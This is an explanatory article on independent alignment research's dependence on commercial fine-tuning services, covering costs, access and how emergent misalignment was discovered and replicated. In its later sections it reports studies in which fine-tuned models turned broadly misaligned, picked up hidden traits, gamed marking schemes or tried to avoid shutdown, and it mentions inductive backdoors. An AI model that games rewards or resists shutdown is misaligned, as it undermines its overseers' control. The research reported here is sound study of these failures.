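# How independent alignment research depends on commercial model providers

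## How hosted fine-tuning works and how it reached small research groups

Alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what their developers and users intend, and how to detect those that do not. Much of it consists of experiments on language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers change a model or its surroundings and measure how its behaviour shifts. The most capable models mostly belong to a few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which keep them on their own computers and sell access over the internet. Independent researchers, whom these companies neither employ nor direct, can therefore run many of their experiments only as customers.

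For several years, model providers sold hosted fine-tuning as well as access to their chat models. Hosted fine-tuning is a service in which a provider trains one of its models further on examples that a customer supplies, then lets the customer use the result. OpenAI ran the service that appears most often in alignment research. In May 2026 it announced that it would wind the service down, and according to the timetable in its *Deprecations*, it will accept no new training jobs after 6 January 2027.

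### What fine-tuning changes in a model

A language model uses billions of numbers, called weights, to turn a passage of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first adjust the weights on an enormous body of text until the model predicts text well, then train it to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning continues this training on a far smaller set of examples.

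In the commonest form, supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt x with a desired answer y. The training program works out how probable the present weights make each token of that answer, and shifts the weights slightly so that the answer becomes more probable. Formally, it lowers the quantity

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. No rule or character trait appears anywhere in this calculation. The examples are all there is, and any general disposition that comes out of them is a by-product, which is exactly what makes the technique useful to alignment researchers. They can train in one narrow habit and look for what else has changed.

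According to Quanta Magazine (2025), Truthful AI, a small non-profit research group in Berkeley, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of risky decisions, such as taking a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $50. The examples did not contain words like "risk", but the tuned model described its own way of making decisions as "bold" and "risk-seeking". The researchers then used computer code with security holes as training examples, and found harmful behaviour across many areas far outside programming. They named this broad effect of training on a narrow set of bad examples "emergent misalignment".

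Adjusting every weight of a large model is expensive. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its own cloud, uses a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. In the standard version, training leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and fits two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. With a rank of 16 (the shorter dimension of the thin matrices), B and A together hold about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. The provider can keep one shared copy of the model and store only the thin matrices for each customer, which probably helps explain the prices below.

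### How a job runs

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes a procedure that requires little data or code. The customer writes a text file with one complete sample conversation on each line. The file needs at least ten lines, and OpenAI reports improvements with 50 to 100. The customer then uploads the file, through a web page or with a few lines of code, and picks a model to start from. This is normally a snapshot, a fixed version with a date in its name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06.

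Users can choose only a few settings. For a supervised job, OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference lists three: the number of epochs (complete passes through the file), the batch size (the number of examples used for each change to the weights) and a multiplier on the learning rate (how large each change is). According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI added a fourth in April 2024, the seed, a number that controls the random elements of a run. Repeating a job with different seeds shows how much of a result is due to chance.

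The job then takes minutes or hours. A sample record in the guide shows a very small job, with 1,700 training tokens in total, finishing in about 15 minutes. When OpenAI launched fine-tuning for GPT-3.5, it screened training files with an automatic filter for unsafe material. Under its later rules, it also tests the finished model in 13 categories of harm and blocks it if too many answers fail in any category. If the model passes, the customer receives a model name beginning with "ft:". They can then send prompts to that name as they would to any other OpenAI model, and they pay for each input and output token.

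Customers receive only the tuned model's name. They cannot download its weights, so they cannot keep a copy, run it elsewhere or compare its weights with the original's. They also cannot see the activations, the intermediate values a network computes on its way to an answer, which researchers use to study how a model arrives at what it writes. OpenAI tells customers that it uses their data to update the weights, but its guide does not describe the algorithm further, so they do not know exactly what the training did. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) offered selected companies extra settings and "parameter efficient" methods, the family LoRA belongs to, "at a larger scale". This wording hints that the ordinary service used something similar on a smaller scale, but does not confirm it. A researcher who sees a surprising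 result on a hosted model is therefore studying the joint effect of the examples and an undisclosed procedure.

### What was on sale, and who could buy it

OpenAI first offered fine-tuning for GPT-3. A forum post apparently from mid-2021, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning Beta Release*, opened the three smaller versions to everyone with access to its programming interface (API) and the largest, Davinci, to people who filled in a form. Training was free during the beta, and customers paid only to use the tuned model. OpenAI asked anyone with academic or research purposes to write to it. On 14 December 2021, OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021) announced that every API customer could tune a model with a single command. But these GPT-3 models were base models, which continue a text and have not been trained as assistants, so researchers could not use them to study how a well-behaved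 assistant comes to misbehave.

On 22 August 2023, OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Training cost $8 per million tokens. At that price, training on a 100,000-token file for three epochs would cost $2.40, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*.

The same announcement promised GPT-4 fine-tuning for the autumn. On 6 November, OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) offered only an "experimental access program", to which developers already active in GPT-3.5 fine-tuning would be able to apply as quality and safety improved. OpenAI explained that GPT-4 needed more work before fine-tuning brought a meaningful gain. A few academics got access separately. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, which lists what each company had done for outside safety researchers,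 names Jacob Steinhardt and Daniel Kang among the people OpenAI gave GPT-4 fine-tuning access in 2023.

OpenAI opened the small GPT-4o mini to fine-tuning on 23 July 2024 and GPT-4o, its flagship, on 20 August. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), developers on any paid tier could tune GPT-4o for $25 per million training tokens. Anyone with a payment card could now retrain a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, that had already been fully trained as an assistant. GPT-4o was overtaken on 12 September, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI did not offer o1-preview for tuning.

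OpenAI later added two more methods. The first, in December 2024, was preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini and made both tunable the same day. On 7 May it made the smaller GPT-4.1 nano tunable and added the second method, reinforcement fine-tuning, for the reasoning model o4-mini. For this method the customer supplies a grader instead of example answers. The grader is a program or a prompt to another model, and it gives each attempt a score. Training then shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide. This is closer to how companies train their own reasoning models, and it lets outsiders study what happens when a grader rewards the wrong thing.

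Reinforcement fine-tuning was also slower, more expensive and harder to access. OpenAI limited it to verified organisations and halved the price for customers who shared their data (*Fine-tuning updates*). The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried it soon after and recommended it to colleagues, with many reservations. In *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, Greenblatt (2025) reported that verification required photos of an identity document and the user's face, that even customers in the highest ordinary tier could start only four jobs a day, and that roughly the smallest possible job still took two hours. The model could not act over several turns, and graders could be Python code or certain OpenAI models, but not humans or other companies' models. OpenAI charged $100 per hour of actual training. In an example from its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning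 API*, a six-hour job includes four billable hours and costs $400.

OpenAI's rivals came later or offered less. The list of company efforts, first drafted before OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning, shows access to fine-tune Anthropic's models for only one outsider, a named researcher, and no such access to Google DeepMind's frontier models. By late 2025 both companies offered some fine-tuning. According to a table by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, Anthropic allowed it for only Claude 3 Haiku, a small and already old model, through Amazon's Bedrock service. Google allowed it for five Gemini models on its Vertex AI cloud, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, its flagship at the time. On this point Google was ahead of OpenAI, whose customers could fine-tune the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini but not GPT-5.

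### What an experiment cost

The insecure-code training set used to study emergent misalignment has 6,000 examples. If each example is 300 tokens long, one pass through the set is 1.8 million tokens, and fine-tuning GPT-4o on it would have cost $45 at August 2024 prices.

A single run is weak evidence, because the outcome varies with the seed and a change in behaviour might come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the insecure code. The researcher therefore needs several seeds and control datasets, such as the same programming requests with secure answers, or requests where the user has a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code. Training with six seeds on each of four datasets takes 24 runs and costs $1,080. If each of the 24 models then answers 5,000 times, with 50 tokens in the question and 200 in the answer, testing adds $22.50 for input (at $3.75 per million tokens) and $360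 for output (at $15 per million). The total is a little over $1,460, excluding any payment for a second model to grade the answers. Until 23 September 2024, OpenAI also gave every organisation a million free training tokens a day, enough for more than half of one run.

For comparison, the same single run would have cost $14.40 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and $54 on Davinci at its last list price.

The alternative was to rent hardware and tune an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. The nearest equivalent to GPT-4o in August 2024 was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Its 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a standard server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so even LoRA at that precision needs two servers. Specialist cloud firms then charged very roughly $3 an hour per chip, or about $48 an hour for the two servers.

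A fine-tuning run takes little computation. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, which gives about 4.4 × 10¹⁸ operations for the run. Sixteen H100s working at 30% of their rated speed would finish in about fifteen minutes, for $12. On paper, renting GPUs was cheaper than paying OpenAI for fine-tuning.

Hardly any small group would have achieved this. Someone has to spread the model over two servers, get the training code to run, find out why it crashed and then set the tuned model up to answer questions, and the meter runs throughout. Holding both servers for one week costs $8,064, more than five times the whole GPT-4o study. What hosted fine-tuning removed was the fixed cost, the idle hardware and the engineer, and fixed costs weigh most on small experiments. (For a group content with a weaker model the case looks different. Llama 3.1 70B needs 140 gigabytes and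 fits on four chips at about $12 an hour, and there the argument from price mostly disappears.)

### Who used it

OpenAI built its fine-tuning service for businesses. Its examples at launch in 2023 included making a chatbot always answer in German and matching a company's brand voice. By April 2024, thousands of organisations had used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models. Alignment researchers can only have been a small share of these users. They were ordinary customers, who often paid the list price and sometimes used free credits from the provider.

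Some researchers worked at small non-profits like Truthful AI, and others in university groups. A third group came through fellowships, now a common way into the field. The best known is MATS, which began as a training scheme for alignment theory. It pairs each scholar with an experienced mentor for around three months and provides a stipend and some money for computing. Staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the mentors. Many scholars are students or people changing career, and most hope to leave with a paper. Losing three weeks to server problems would take up about a quarter of a scholar's project, whereas a hosted job started in the morning could give a result by the evening.

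Hosted fine-tuning also made it easier for sceptics to test published results. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* questioned the original interpretation of the insecure-code result, suggesting that fine-tuning may have only disabled the controls added to the underlying text predictor. To test this, the researchers trained GPT-4o on the published file through the API for one epoch with the default settings, at a batch size of four. The 6,000 examples produced 1,500 weight updates. On the assumptions above, their copy of the disputed model cost about $45 to train.

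*Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, another outside project, could start from the same GPT-4o snapshot as the original study, and tested whether training on good examples can repair a model that bad examples have misaligned. The repair used an open-weight Llama model and free training software, but the project still relied on OpenAI for the rest: GPT-4o wrote new training data, the hosted service fine-tuned GPT-4o as a subject of study, and o4-mini judged the answers.

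## What counts as dependence, and how much alignment research has it

*Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* used OpenAI models to write training data and judge answers, and it also relied on OpenAI for GPT-4o itself. Another model could have done the writing and judging, but only OpenAI could supply GPT-4o. To judge how much a project depends on a provider, one therefore needs to know what the project would lose without that provider and whether it could get the same thing elsewhere.

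### Four kinds of independence

Researchers can be independent of a provider in four ways, and often are in some but not others. They are independent in employment if the provider neither pays their salaries nor directs their work. They are financially independent if their grants, stipends and computing credits come from somewhere else. They are independent in access if they could continue their experiments after the provider closed their account. They are independent in publishing if the provider has no say over whether or when they publish their findings, or how they word them.

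A professor who lives on a government grant and runs every experiment on GPT-4o is independent in employment and funding but depends entirely on OpenAI for model access. A safety researcher at OpenAI is in nearly the opposite position, with access that no outsider can buy but an employer that can decide what gets published. People who call a group "independent" tend to mean employment and funding. Hosted fine-tuning affected only access, by letting outsiders use much stronger models on terms that the seller could change.

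### How deep a dependence goes

Researchers rarely have either full access to a model or none. Three questions give a fair idea of how dependent a project is on a provider: can the provider end the work, how hard would it be to switch, and would the result still answer the same question after switching?

A provider can cut off a researcher's access to anything that runs only on its own computers by shutting down the service, refusing the researcher as a customer, or raising the price beyond their budget. A downloaded model or a saved set of answers on the researcher's own disk stays usable in all three cases.

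The effort and expense of switching models vary widely. Changing the grader model in a script might take an afternoon. Moving a GPT-4o fine-tuning study to the largest Llama model made it several times as expensive and required finding a capable engineer.

Whether the result survives a switch to another model depends on the research question. Finding out whether GPT-4o, a model that very many people were using, turns harmful after training on insecure code requires GPT-4o itself. Any model that shows the effect is enough to establish that narrow training can produce broad harm, although one model's failure to show it is only weak evidence that it can't. Two groups could therefore run the same job on the same file and depend on OpenAI to quite different degrees if they were asking different questions.

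The degree of dependence also varies greatly with what the closed model is used for. It may be the subject of study, or it may be a research tool that writes data, grades answers or runs code in an experiment about something else. Replacing the subject tends to change the research question. Tools are easier to replace, though some more than others. A model that writes training examples is needed only once, because the examples can still be used after the model is withdrawn, whereas a grader has to be available whenever researchers want new scores that they can compare with the old ones.

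Graders are also only partly interchangeable. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to score how "evil" a model's answers were, then had Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score 1,000 of the same answers. The scores correlated at about 0.6 on average, roughly as well as GPT-5.4's scores did with human ratings. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) also found a correlation of 0.6 between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) found a higher correlation, about 0.9, between the open-weight Qwen 3 32B and GPT-4.1-mini. A correlation of 0.6 is good enough to detect a large effect, but too low for comparing 6% under one grader with 9% under another. A group that loses its grader can probably keep its main conclusion, but it will have to rescore its old answers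 with the replacement before comparing them with new ones.

### Four hard cases

A non-profit that fine-tunes GPT-4o at list price with its own donors' money is independent in employment and funding, and can publish freely within the terms of use, but it depends entirely on OpenAI for access. OpenAI can end the work by withdrawing that access, and the findings would then stay relevant only if they were about language models in general. Free credits from OpenAI would change little, because they would add only a small financial dependence to the existing dependence on access. Asking only who funded the work would therefore miss nearly all of the non-profit's dependence on OpenAI.

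A fellowship scholar whose mentor works at Anthropic or Google DeepMind is harder to classify. If the scholar lives on the programme's stipend and runs every experiment on an open-weight model, the project is about as independent in access as a project can be. On paper it is independent in employment too, because the company pays the scholar nothing. But a mentor who picks the question and decides which results to pursue is directing the research, and it is not obvious whether the mentor does so privately or on the company's behalf. A practical test is whether the company can block publication. If the mentor is a co-author and needs the employer's clearance before the paper goes out, the company has a veto and the scholar is not fully free to publish. Without such a rule, the company has influence at most, including any that comes from the scholar's hope of a job there.

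An outside evaluator who tests a model before its release is the most dependent party in terms of access, though it may look the most independent because it has its own staff, premises and perhaps funds. One company has the model, decides who sees it and for how long, and can attach conditions on what the evaluator may publish. The evaluator cannot switch to another company's model, because its purpose is to learn about this one. To be less dependent, it would need a right of access that did not rest on the company's goodwill, which more grant money would not provide.

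A group that tunes an open-weight model on a rented service also depends on a provider, because the host can close its account at any time. But other hosts can offer the same weights, and at worst the group can rent bare machines and do the work itself. It loses some days or weeks, then can continue studying the same question with the same model. This holds only if the group can download the model it has trained. If the host keeps the tuned weights, as OpenAI does, the group has to train again elsewhere, and with different training code it may not get quite the same model.

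### How much research needs a frontier model

An analysis of 521 AI safety papers and blog posts, which appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2026, offers some numbers. Its author wanted to test a claim often heard from the heads of AI companies, that safety research needs ever more capable models to work on. The entries came from three annual surveys of the field, for 2023 to 2025. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took the text of each entry, the models it had used and the best model of its day, and assigned a score from 1 to 4:

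| Score | Meaning | Contributions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No need for experiments on AI models (a proof, for example) | 59 | 12.4% |
| 2 | Weaker or older models were enough | 248 | 52.0% |
| 3 | "Capability-assisted": stronger models materially improved the work, but its central finding also held on weaker ones | 157 | 32.9% |
| 4 | "Frontier-dependent": the central finding required frontier capability or access | 13 | 2.7% |

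The classifier had too little information to categorize the remaining 44 entries. Nine of the thirteen frontier-dependent papers had an author at a frontier company, and only three were known to have none.

Dependence varies widely between kinds of research. All 43 papers on theory scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of those on interpretability, which studies what goes on inside a network. Among papers on evaluations and benchmarks, 62.5% were capability-assisted. Influential work also relied more on strong models. In the top quarter by citations per year, the capability-assisted share rose to 47.9% and the frontier-dependent share to 7.3%.

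The labels are uncertain. The author checked only ten of them by hand and agreed exactly with the model on five. The other five were off by one level, and the model had given the higher score in four of those, so the capability-assisted group is probably somewhat too large. None of the ten involved a score of 4, so the check did not measure the accuracy of the most quoted figure. There is indirect support for that figure, though. When the author had the model reclassify a random sample of 100 papers with a rubric deliberately tilted towards finding dependence, it still labelled only 5% as frontier-dependent.

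A deeper problem is that the sample includes only research that was completed and published. If outsiders can't access a company's newest models, they will publish few papers that require them, and a count of published papers will understate the need. The count also leaves out work that companies did but didn't publish. The 2.7% figure therefore reflects the access researchers had, and it doesn't show how much they would have done with more.

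### Why an old closed model is still closed

The scale is also limited as a measure of dependence on providers because it measures how capable a model is, which has little to do with how much control the provider has over a project. GPT-4o was just as closed after o1-preview overtook it. The analysis lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus among the "non-frontier" models when it explains one of its scores. A project that fine-tuned only GPT-4o in 2025 could therefore score a 2, meaning that it needed no frontier model, and still have to stop if OpenAI closed its account.

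The same dataset also shows which models the papers used, which is more relevant here. Among 330 papers with identifiable models, 64.2% used both open and closed models, 25.8% used only open-weight models, 8.2% used only closed models through a provider's API, and 1.8% used only a company's internal models. In total, about 74% used at least one closed model, as did about 87% of the 93 highly cited papers. The highly cited papers differ mainly in that they more often combined open and closed models. Only 12.9% of them used open-weight models alone, while 11.8% used only a provider's API, compared with 8.2% overall.

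A paper can use a closed model without depending on it much. The mixed category includes both a study of Llama that used GPT-4o only for grading and a study of GPT-4o with a quick check on Llama. By the three questions above, the first is a mild case of dependence and the second a severe one. The figures therefore give only a rough range. A provider could have stopped at least the 8.2% of papers that used only closed models, and could have damaged at most about 72%, counting the mixed ones. This range includes papers by the companies' own staff. Even its lower end is three times the share of work that needed frontier capability.

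### Prompting and fine-tuning

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, studied how researchers use open and closed models. They reviewed highly cited papers from any field that named certain models in the title or abstract. Researchers used GPT-4 or Claude 3 in 129 of these papers, published from 2022 to 2024. All of them prompted the model, meaning that they sent it text and studied its output, and none fine-tuned it. A separate, targeted search found eight papers in which researchers had fine-tuned closed models, all of them versions of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and all through OpenAI.

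The results were very different for open-weight models. Of 258 papers that needed access to the weights, over two-thirds fine-tuned a model and 27% examined its internals. Miller and colleagues judged that most of this work could not have run on OpenAI's service, because it used training methods or settings that OpenAI did not offer, or more data than OpenAI accepted.

Part of this contrast comes from the review's design. It excluded papers that only prompted an open-weight model, since closed models can be prompted too, so tuning was bound to be common in its open sample. The closed sample had no tuning mostly because of what providers offered. Hardly anyone could tune GPT-4, and a paper on tuning GPT-4o had little time to collect citations before the sample ended. The review also covers every field, and alignment researchers probably tune closed models more often than chemists do, so its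 result doesn't show that almost nobody in alignment tuned them.

The review supports the claim that prompting is by far the most common use of closed models. Prompting makes researchers less dependent on a provider than fine-tuning does. The provider can still end the work, but a prompt written for one chat model will run on another with small changes, so switching is easy, and the result carries over unless it was about that particular model. Fewer researchers fine-tune closed models, but they depend more on the provider because they study a model they made on its computers and cannot take away. The end of a fine-tuning service should therefore affect only a small share of papers, but severely.

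Miller and colleagues say a major obstacle to building a research agenda on a provider's API is "the dependency it creates." They cite OpenAI's decision, during their project, to cut the largest training file it accepted from one gigabyte to 512 megabytes. That cut hardly mattered for alignment research, which can use much smaller files. The insecure-code file, for example, is about seven megabytes.

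### Did emergent misalignment need GPT-4o?

Counts like these cannot show whether a particular discovery required a particular provider, so it helps to follow one result closely. Emergent misalignment is the obvious choice because the research began on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and many groups have since looked for the effect in models they could download. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in a preprint in February 2025, and Nature published the work in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

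The paper also used models other than GPT-4o. According to Nature Asia's summary, the effect arose in several models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. A later study, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), reports that the original effect was most pronounced in GPT-4o and this Qwen model. But the headline figures are for GPT-4o. A Japanese summary from Nature Asia reports that the tuned version wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to selected unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model.

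One of Nature's referees raised this point. Besides the eight questions behind the 20% figure, the researchers had used 48 others that they had fixed in advance. In the *Peer Review File* published with the paper, the referee observes that every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to those 48 questions around 3% of the time or less, and concludes, "The main result is on GPT-4o." GPT-4o's own rate also fell sharply on them, to 6% according to Schreiber and Goldstein. On this fairer set of questions, then, all the rates were low, and GPT-4o's was about twice the next highest.

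The researchers replied that the exact rate mattered less than the existence of the effect, and pointed to work that had come out since. Turner and colleagues had tuned open-weight models of 0.5 to 32 billion weights on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, and had reached misalignment rates of up to 40%. The reply also cites Chua and colleagues, who had tested a closed and an open-weight model on similar data. Their results appear below as the *Peer Review File* gives them, except for the zero, which comes from Schreiber and Goldstein:

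| Training examples | GPT-4.1 (closed) | Qwen3-32B (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 48% | 18% |
| Bad legal advice | 40% | 5% |
| Bad security advice | 51% | 14% |
| Insecure code | 48% | 0% |

These second-hand numbers are not exact. Schreiber and Goldstein quote about 42% for Qwen3-32B on medical data from the same work, presumably for different questions or a different setting. Still, bad advice works on both models, though less well on the open one, while insecure code works only on the closed one.

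Later studies found much the same on a larger scale. Schreiber and Goldstein first reproduced the insecure-code result on GPT-4o, then ran the same training on twelve open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model on insecure and on secure code with two random seeds, and counted the effect as consistent only if the insecure version scored significantly worse with both seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B met this standard. DeepSeek's alignment fell by 3.74 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.38 for GPT-4o. Training on reckless medical advice instead made all twelve models misaligned.

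Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tuned eight open-weight models, the largest with 70 billion weights, on thirteen datasets. On average, models tuned on insecure code scored 0.00 on the original eight questions, and models tuned on incorrect financial advice scored 0.18. The zero was partly due to the choice of questions. On a broader test with 3,202 items, the insecure-code models did become more discriminatory, moving 18% of the way from their starting rate to the worst possible rate. Some of the apparent difference between closed and open models may therefore come from how researchers tested for the effect.

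The form of the examples also explains some of it. Li and colleagues rewrote advice training sets as code, and code training sets as advice, while keeping the content the same. Changing the format cut the effect by 52.5% on average, and advice produced much more misalignment than code. The original discovery happened to use a kind of data that works poorly on small models.

With better data, small models are enough. Paulo and colleagues, at the non-profit EleutherAI, trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and got misaligned answers about 45% of the time. The effect appeared in every model they tried, including one with a billion weights. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), however, only one of six small tuned models showed a clear effect, at 18%, plus or minus 8 points. The researchers believe that the ordinary chat data they mixed into the training suppressed it.

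Whether GPT-4o was necessary therefore depends on the stage of the research. For studying emergent misalignment now, it plainly is not. For discovering it, access to GPT-4o probably made a real difference. A group with the insecure-code file and only a 7-billion-weight model would most likely have seen nothing, and with a 32-billion-weight model it might have seen a few odd answers and put them down to noise. Large enough open-weight models did exist, but few small groups would have rented the servers to try one on a hunch. (A group that had started with bad medical advice could have found the effect on a small model, but nobody knew that yet.)

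Because GPT-4o was closed, researchers outside OpenAI were limited in how they could study the causes of its misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) worked at OpenAI, and in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* they reported two experiments that no customer could have run. In the first, they split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million components and found one, which they named the "toxic persona", that made the original model misaligned when they strengthened it and made misaligned versions behave better when they weakened it. In the second, they repeated the tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became misaligned to a similar degree. Customers also could not examine a model partway through training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that they could often avoid emergent misalignment in open-weight models by stopping early, with most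 of the coding task already learned, but OpenAI gave them no intermediate versions of GPT-4o. They could only train it again at 3% of the default learning rate, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

Closed models still have an advantage for studying how strong the effect is in the most capable systems, which remains an open question. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the effect is more severe in larger models, with a correlation between size and severity of 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical advice. If that is right, experiments on a 7-billion-weight model could badly understate the problem. The evidence is mixed, since Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship with size among their eight models, but none of those reached the 200 billion weights above which insecure code consistently produced the effect. GPT-4o's position on the insecure-code trend line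 is also uncertain, because OpenAI has not published the model's size and the researchers used an outside estimate of 200 billion weights.

By 2026 a group could study emergent misalignment with hardly any help from a provider. Paulo and colleagues used gradients, which determine how training changes each weight, to estimate which training examples did the most damage. OpenAI's customers never see these gradients. When the group removed the most influential fifth of the examples, the misalignment rate fell from 45% to about 40%. Removing the least influential fifth instead raised it to almost 55%. The models and the main grader were all open-weight, but the training examples came from Wang and colleagues, who had used GPT-4o to write them.

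## Which research questions cheap fine-tuning favoured

Emergent misalignment was one of a series of findings that small groups made using a similar method. They wrote an unusual set of training examples, paid OpenAI to fine-tune a model on it, and then asked the model about largely unrelated topics. So many people may have run these experiments because they are a good way to learn about alignment, or simply because OpenAI sold the fine-tuning they required.

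### The argument that access steered the field

Hosted fine-tuning may have steered research towards one type of experiment, in which researchers change the training data and observe the model's behaviour. It made these experiments cheap, and people with a few months and a small budget choose cheap experiments. Once one gives a striking result, other researchers repeat and extend it, so a small initial bias can grow into a research area.

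None of this is obviously true. Showing that the service made one type of experiment cheap in particular would require comparing its price with the cost of doing the same experiment on rented hardware, and with the cost of quite different experiments. It is harder to show that low prices decided what people studied. If a group already has its question and picks the cheapest way to answer it, price has changed only its method. Better evidence would be a question that researchers dropped, or never took up, because no provider sold what it required. The researchers who followed may have come for the convenient tool or for the interesting result, and telling which requires looking at their stated reasons and their choice of models.

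### From reversed facts to antique bird names

Owain Evans, the research lead of Truthful AI, co-wrote a series of papers that relied on this method from 2023 to 2025, beginning with work on GPT-3. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that training GPT-3 on "A is B" did not teach it "B is A". The researchers invented facts about fictional people, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They put the facts into 3,600 short sentences and tuned GPT-3 on them through OpenAI's API. When the training sentences gave the description before the name, the largest GPT-3 could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time.

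OpenAI gave the group free credits through its researcher access programme. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, provided hardware, and the researchers repeated the test on Meta's first Llama models. MATS and Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, also supported them. Tuning would have cost little even without the credits. If the sentences averaged 30 tokens, ten passes through the file on the largest GPT-3 would have cost about $32 at list price.

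Evans and others then looked at facts that no single training example contains. Developers might try to make a model safe by deleting dangerous knowledge from its training text, and *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could piece such knowledge together from scattered hints. In one of five tasks, the researchers tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and cities with code names such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single distance gave the answer. The tuned model named the right city 56% of the time. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers tried both. Three of the researchers worked on the project as fellows of Astra, a Berkeley programme similar to MATS, and OpenAI supplied credits and access to GPT-4 fine-tuning.

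The next experiments were about what models know about themselves. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict features of its own answers, such as whether it would continue a list of numbers with an odd or an even one. They then trained a second model to predict the same features of the first model's answers. The first model's predictions were more accurate, which suggests that it drew on something besides the training data they shared. In an interview with Filan (2025), *Owain Evans on LLM Psychology*, Evans put the cost of the paper's experiments at tens of thousands of dollars, "maybe $50,000". The cost was high because GPT-4 was expensive to tune and the design called for many combinations of models. An Astra fellowship and a grant from Open Philanthropy supported the work.

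In January 2025 Betley and colleagues published *Tell me about yourself*, which contains the experiment with GPT-4o and risky choices. Evans described it to Filan as a follow-up to *Connecting the Dots*, with an assistant's habits in place of cities and functions. The group also trained models to play a game in which one player manipulates the other into saying a secret word. They wanted one more example, and Evans suggested insecure code that Anthropic had used in an older study. The models tuned on it rated themselves as poorly aligned. Betley asked them open-ended questions to see whether that was true, which led to the discovery of emergent misalignment. Evans says they found it "in a way by accident". One training run on GPT-4o cost about $32, according to *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a list of ideas for further work by two members of the team.

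Three more papers followed before the end of 2025. In July, Cloud and colleagues, several of them in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They prompted a "teacher" model to love cats, had it write lists of numbers, threw out anything that was not a number, and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often. They found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also found it in a small open-weight Qwen model.

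In *School of Reward Hacks*, published in August, Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and some other models on about a thousand examples of an assistant gaming the marking scheme on harmless tasks, such as writing a poem. GPT-4.1 then showed unrelated bad behaviour, including attempts to avoid being shut down. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, published in December, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to use outdated names for birds. In conversations about other subjects, it began to respond as if it were still the nineteenth century, for instance by citing the telegraph as a recent invention.

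These researchers chose closed models according to what OpenAI let them fine-tune. They moved from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as each became tunable, and stayed with GPT-4.1 when GPT-5 came out because they could not tune GPT-5. It is less clear that OpenAI's product list also determined their research questions, since most of the papers include an open-weight model, which gave the researchers another way to run at least a small version of the experiment.

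### What the services could not support

Nearly all of these papers report an effect of training a model on certain data. Other researchers who tried to explain or remove these effects generally needed more than OpenAI sold.

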